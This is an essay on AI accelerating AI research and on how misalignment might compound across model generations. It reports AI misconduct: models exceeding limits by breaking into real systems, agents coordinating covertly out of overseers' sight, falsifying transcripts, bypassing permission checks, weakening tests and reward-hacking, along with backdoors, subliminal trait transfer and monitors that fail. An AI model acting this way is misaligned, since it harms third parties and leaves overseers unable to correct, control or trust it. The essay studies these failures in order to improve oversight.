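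On METR's central figures, AI accounts for 80% of the 90% increase in the pace of progress, so it has raised the pace by about 72%. If we instead use the estimate that includes all developers and credit AI with half of the increase, it has raised the pace by only 20%.

### Why a faster laboratory isn't necessarily a better improver

Suppose a laboratory doubles its pace after hiring more researchers, buying more chips and renting a better coding agent from a competitor. None of these three changes is strong self-improvement, because the researchers and chips are part of the budget, which a same-start comparison holds equal, and the laboratory didn't make the agent.

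Claude is different because Anthropic built it in earlier rounds. If Claude caused most of the acceleration, then the company as a whole has made itself better at making improvements, which would be strong self-improvement. The 80% therefore matters more than the 1.9, but it is also harder to check, because no one can observe how the same company would have progressed without Claude.

Even if a new agent doubled the pace of progress, that would still be far from a runaway process, because progress could then hold steady at the new rate. Whether the pace would keep rising depends on the growth condition that Eth and Davidson tried to estimate.

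Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, has calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training computing power and "compute multipliers", improvements in method that have the same effect as having more computing power. If only the methods speed up, they have to do more than double their pace to double the total. Where $g_T$ and $g_M$ were the original growth rates of training computing power and methods, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

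$$2 + \frac{g_T}{g_M}$$

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress, with computing power growing no faster than before, requires the rate of new methods to triple if methods and computing power had been growing equally fast, or to rise 2.5 times if methods had been growing twice as fast. New methods come from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments is fixed, tripling the rate of new methods takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because the easier discoveries also run out faster. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

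So effective labour can increase tenfold while progress only doubles, because most of the additional labour in effect goes into waiting for experiments and into harder problems.

### Where the next bottleneck might be

Some economists argue that more research labour would achieve little without a matching increase in computing power. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks METR's result counts against the strictest form of this view, because labour grew much faster than before while computing power did not, and progress still roughly doubled (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). Tadepalli's argument would weaken this conclusion, because the strict view hasn't really been tested if computing power for experiments rose along with labour.

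Davidson distinguishes three links in the feedback loop: how much research labour a more capable model supplies, how much that labour adds to total research effort, and how much progress the effort produces. After the assessment, Davidson is much more confident in the first link but only a little more confident in the other two. Computing power could still become the limit later, and some new methods may appear only when laboratories train larger models. Davidson concludes that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but that whether progress then keeps accelerating "still could go either way". Even without that acceleration, Davidson says, full automation would make progress two to three times faster.

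Other bottlenecks are organisational. Anthropic is short of human code review, and its staff now have far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. AI can take over much of the reviewing, but choosing among the ideas is harder to hand over because models are weakest at it. Anthropic suggests that finding and removing such bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill.

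METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers have to take this largely on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing risks from its models, sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

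METR has twice questioned how Anthropic assesses this risk. In May 2026, it judged that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and it didn't account for the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

Anthropic's next report, in August, kept the risk at "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes less confidence behind that rating because models had begun to reach the top scores on the company's best tests. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too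 high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader of the public report could easily have concluded that they were well below it.

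In early November, Anthropic stated in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing that it had done so. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim to have observed the required acceleration from its current models. The policy counts either observed or expected acceleration, so the announcement does not establish whether AI has already doubled the pace of progress. Cotra, reading the policy alongside METR's assessment, thinks AI has already doubled it.

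### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These records would help decide between METR's explanation and those of nostalgebraist and Tadepalli.

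METR also disclosed other weak points in the process. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission can't easily replace a duty to disclose. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

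A company could publish some of the most useful evidence without revealing its methods. For example, it could report how its computing power for experiments, its research staff and its use of agents have changed each quarter, as multiples of a starting value. This would show whether Tadepalli's assumption about experiments is right. The company could also run a same-start comparison between teams using this year's and last year's agents, with research projects assigned at random and outsiders scoring the results. Scoring finished work would avoid METR's difficulty timing people who run several agents at once.

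## What happens when a system passes unseen failures to its successors

Claude's faults can reach later models through whatever share of Anthropic's research Claude now does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend.

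For that to happen, five things have to be true:

1. AI systems do a substantial part of the work of building their successors.
2. Some failures escape the evaluator.
3. Successors inherit some of those failures.
4. People take longer to find an inherited failure than the system takes to produce its next generation.
5. At least one inherited failure could cost people control.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that evidence for one step in such an argument doesn't automatically support the others. But preventing any one step would block this route to disaster, though there may be other routes.

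AI systems already do enough of the work of building their successors to pass on faults, though Anthropic says that no system yet designs its successor by itself. A model that writes training code, produces training examples or grades a candidate model's answers can affect the next model even if people make every major decision.

### Failures that escaped the tests

In four incidents, Claude models taking part in cybersecurity exercises gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic later attributed the models' behaviour to a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

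Anthropic had described milder forms of both tendencies in its published reports on earlier models, but its audits before release gave no warning of anything this severe. Its testers had never used a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and nobody had foreseen that these conditions would make the tendencies dangerous. Anthropic has since added a test of this kind and thinks other gaps probably remain.

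### What a successor can inherit

An agent can pass on a fault through its harness, as with the coding agent that saved a way around a permission check as a reusable skill. This can happen without unsafe intent. Gong and colleagues note that an agent may summarise a successful method and leave out the conditions that made it safe. Faults in a model's weights can also persist. In research that Gong and colleagues cite, researchers deliberately trained hidden behaviours into models, and those behaviours survived later safety training.

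Training data is a less obvious way for a failure to pass from one system to the next. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers. When they asked the copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The training data contained no references to animals, so a person checking it would have found nothing wrong.

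The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so a successor that a company trains from scratch should be less exposed than one that starts from its predecessor's weights. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) reproduced the effect but found it fragile, since small changes such as rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. These experiments show that a trait can pass through innocent-looking data, but not that dangerous traits commonly do so in commercial training.

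A fault can also become less common in later models. When Anthropic simulated part of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Mythos 5 seems to have been unusually bad, so some of this drop may just be a return to normal. But the tendency to interpret evidence conveniently has generally declined across Anthropic's released models, and the company suspects that changes in training are responsible, though it never found a single root cause.

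When several models have the same fault, one may have passed it to another, or all of them may have learned it from the same flawed training task. Gong and colleagues say that telling these cases apart requires a record of where each change came from and independent tests of the descendants. The repair depends on the cause, because removing a predecessor's outputs from the training data won't fix a fault that comes from a task every generation trains on.

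### How long detection took

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, traces the behaviour behind the attack to 8 May, more than two months earlier, when a training task accidentally required files the agent could not reach. On 12 May another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file, although OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of these training environments. Other agents found such notes and added their own.

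An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI repaired the affected service and restarted the tests, but the people leading the response didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that another alert on 19 July led to a full investigation, which connected the agents to the attack the next day.

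Much of the evidence was available throughout, but people failed to recognize its significance, and communication failed between those who had seen the warning signs and those who could stop the work. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

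METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the earlier events in training, so the account of how the behaviour developed there comes from OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

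One of the four cybersecurity incidents at Anthropic happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic missed it in its first search, which covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, and by the time the company found it, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5 had caused other incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and reports that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on 18 July it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took more than two months to find out, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia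 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. They found the tip marked as spam in the website's records, and it had never reached an investigator.

| Incident | Began | Company recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' unauthorised messages and later attack | 12 May | 20 July | 69 days |
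| Early Claude Opus 4.6 entering real systems | January | August | About seven months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | More than two months |

These cases show that finding a fault can take longer than building the next generation, but they don't show how often this happens. Companies have little reason to report a fault they caught within minutes, and they can't report one they haven't found. The delay matters more when generations come faster. New models usually arrive months apart, whereas the Agentic Harness Engineering experiment completed ten rounds in about 32 hours. At that rate, a harness would go through more than 500 rounds in 69 days. Harness edits are easier to undo than changes to a model, but someone would first have to find the original mistake among 500 rounds of later work.

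### Twenty generations

A simple model shows how small risks add up. Suppose that each generation gains a serious flaw with probability $p$, and that the evaluator catches a share $d$ of such flaws. The chance that at least one has slipped through after $n$ generations is

$$1-\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If $p$ is 5% and the evaluator catches 90% of flaws, an undetected flaw enters on average once every 200 generations. The table shows the chance that this has happened at least once.

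| Share of flaws caught | After 20 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 39% |
| 50% | 40% | 92% |

These figures include every flaw that went undetected, even those that have since disappeared. Suppose that half of the undetected flaws vanish in each generation, because later tests find them or because training doesn't pass them on. The chance that the current system carries one then levels off at about 1% if the evaluator catches 90% of new flaws, and at about 5% if it catches half. So the risk keeps growing over generations only if undetected flaws tend to persist.

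Flaws are more likely to persist if the maker and the checker share them. Suppose that a quarter of serious flaws are shared, and that the checker catches only 10% of those but 90% of the rest. It then catches 70% overall, and the chance that a flaw slips through within 20 generations rises from 10% to 26%. The company might not realise this if its engineers tested the checker by planting flaws they had thought of themselves. Those might not include any shared ones, and the checker would then appear to catch 90%.

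Testing again in the next generation doesn't help much if the new checker descends from the same model. Gong and colleagues add that a company may reinforce its evaluator's blind spots each time it revises the evaluator using outputs the evaluator selected. An inherited flaw could also damage the checker. If it lowered the share of flaws the checker catches from 90% to 50%, every later generation would be five times as likely to add another undetected flaw.

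All the inputs here are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real series of models. The 10% result is also not the probability of a catastrophe. If one in a hundred of the undetected flaws could cause people to lose control, that probability would be 0.1%.

### Selection without diagnosis

Evolution produced eyes and brains without diagnosing faults. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit their parents' traits. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic this way, without any analysis of how the drug kills them. A series of AI systems could improve by the same process, with selection by score instead of survival. Strong self-improvement would then not require traces, explanations of failures or observability.

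This is largely right for capability. AIDE² improved its research agent by keeping or rejecting each rewrite based only on its score. Capability growth requires varied candidates, a score that tends to rise with ability, and a way for successors to inherit what worked. If a fault lowers the score, selection tends to remove it even if nobody notices it. Detailed records can make the search more efficient, as they did for Lee and colleagues, but a developer with enough computing power could do without them.

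Safety also depends on the faults that don't lower the score. Selection doesn't tend to remove a fault that doesn't affect the score. If 1% of candidates carry such a fault and all later versions eventually descend from a single candidate, there is a 1% chance that every later version will have it. A fault that raises the score is much more likely to spread. If candidates with the fault leave 10% more successors than the others in each round, their share grows from 1% to more than half in 49 rounds.

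Biology has faults like these. Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, usually appears in middle age, after many carriers have had children, so natural selection does little to remove it. Similarly, a fault that appears only after a model's release has no effect on the tests used to decide whether to release it. Evolution removes a deadly trait when its carriers die and others survive. People can't rely on that process for a failure that would make them lose control, because they might not get another attempt.

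OpenAI found a similar process in training. During a run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, agents increasingly tried to cheat by searching for hidden files and testing the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to do similar things in its cybersecurity tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that earned a perfect score by weakening a check had also benefited from a process that selected agents without diagnosing their failures.

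Developers could include safety in the score used for selection. Gong and colleagues recommend something like this, with security checks deciding which changes the system may keep. This works well for known failures. Nobody can write a specific check for a failure that hasn't been identified, although a broader check may still help. When Anthropic added more training tasks meant to encourage good behaviour, models also interpreted evidence more fairly in a test that the company had kept out of training. Selection can therefore reduce some faults that nobody specifically targeted. But Anthropic could tell this had worked only because it had the separate test, which it built after investigating the incidents.

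### From an inherited flaw to a loss of control

The claim that an inherited failure could lead people to lose control has the least direct evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines the extreme case, permanent human disempowerment, as humanity losing both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of getting it back. Handing decisions to AI systems doesn't meet this definition by itself, because people may still be able to replace the systems or revise the arrangement.

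The incidents of 2026 fell far short of this. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned exercises or tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents did more damage and worked together, but the company still stopped the evaluations, cut off access to the model mainly responsible and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI nevertheless calls the attack a "warning shot" and says the capabilities of today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible.

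An inherited flaw is most dangerous if it interferes with correction. A tendency to send false police tips is harmful, but people can notice it and train it away. A tendency to approve unsafe successors would be harder to reverse, because each approval would put another flawed system in charge of the next decision. None of the incidents involved a model that did this. For it to happen, a system would need the tendency, enough authority over testing that people stopped checking its decisions, and enough capability that they had trouble taking that authority back.

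*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, restrain and stop them. The gap can widen without control failing if the safeguards were much stronger than necessary, and control can already be inadequate even if the gap stays the same. Nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, so a company can't use the idea to work out which generation would be the first it couldn't control.

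The argument that inherited failures could lead to catastrophe is plausible but incomplete. Failures do escape tests, some traits can pass between models, and detection has taken months. But the argument lacks evidence that serious flaws persist through many generations, or that one would survive every later attempt to correct it.

### Reasoning that people can read

Much of today's monitoring depends on models writing out their reasoning before they act. A person or another model can sometimes tell from this reasoning that an agent is about to do something wrong. OpenAI now monitors such reasoning in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

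There are signs that this will become harder. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It found that leading models increasingly solve difficult problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, from November 2026, found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training. If so, developers can't easily make models more capable while keeping their reasoning as readable as before.

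Even readable reasoning can mislead. In its first report on its incidents, in July, Anthropic concluded that Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, as it had repeatedly written. Researchers then reran the model from points in the middle of the Mythos 5 incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

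In the generational model, if reasoning became less readable, the evaluator would catch a smaller share of serious flaws. Suppose it misses 10% of them at first, and this miss rate is multiplied by 1.1 each generation. By the twentieth generation it misses 61%, and the chance that it has missed at least one serious flaw along the way is about 25%, compared with 10% if the miss rate had stayed constant.

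### If successors get better at finding flaws

The catch rate could also rise. Anthropic considers it possible that future models will be aligned and capable enough to discover safety methods that people haven't found, or wise enough to halt development if they can't. If the share of flaws missed started at 10% and halved in each generation, the chance that one ever slipped through would stay at about 1%, however many generations followed. Over many generations, whether detection improves may matter more than how good it was at the start.

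AI systems already do some investigative work that people couldn't. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Anthropic also reports that its new monitors, which can block an action while the model is working, reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

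But these results concern behaviour that Anthropic already knew to look for, and better detection of it may not carry over to failures Anthropic hasn't yet identified. A second type of monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, caught two of the three incidents it was tested on but would have missed the one Anthropic considers most worrying, which involved Mythos 5.

The hopeful case also depends on the first system in the series being aligned, so that it can help find faults in the second, which can help with the third. But if the first system has a flaw that it can't recognise, later systems may inherit the flaw while reporting fewer and fewer faults. Either series could look like steady progress to the systems in it, so telling the two apart takes evidence that the systems don't control.

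### What monitoring successors requires

Some of that evidence has to come from independent evaluators, meaning people, simple programs and models that don't descend from the system being tested. In the example with shared flaws, adding an unrelated evaluator that caught half of what the first one missed would lower the chance of a flaw going undetected within 20 generations from 26% to 14%. Outside evaluators also need time and access. METR had six days at OpenAI, whereas its agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four cybersecurity incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information.

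Evaluators also need records that the system can't edit. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face attack. All the changes were small, but a single altered entry can mislead an investigator about what caused a failure. At least one copy of the trace should therefore be stored where the agent can't alter it. To recall a faulty line of systems, a company must also record which models, data and tools went into each successor. Gong and colleagues warn that removing the original source of a fault may not remove its effects from descendants.

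Staged release gives a company more time to find failures that are slow to detect. The company can first run a successor in isolation, then give it a few low-risk tasks, and only later let it write training code or judge other models. It keeps the predecessor available in case it needs to go back. The stages have to begin well before the public release, because both companies' serious incidents happened during internal work. OpenAI found that running a model with the instructions and harness of the public ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running without those protections.

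The right length for each stage depends on how long faults take to appear. If serious faults typically take 70 days to appear, a two-week trial will miss most of them. Waiting 70 days before each new generation would limit a company to about five generations a year, and some faults would still take longer to appear. To shorten the wait safely, the company would have to detect faults sooner.

Finally, someone must be able and willing to halt the system. The alert of 27 June reached OpenAI's staff, but they let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company already has a program that blocks an agent's attempt to escape its test environment,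 ends the task and alerts a person.

These precautions take computing power and time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers. Staged release takes time, and a company may be reluctant to delay while its competitors carry on. Anthropic argues that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which laboratory leads. It expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. However, training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and no system yet exists to verify that developers have slowed down or paused.
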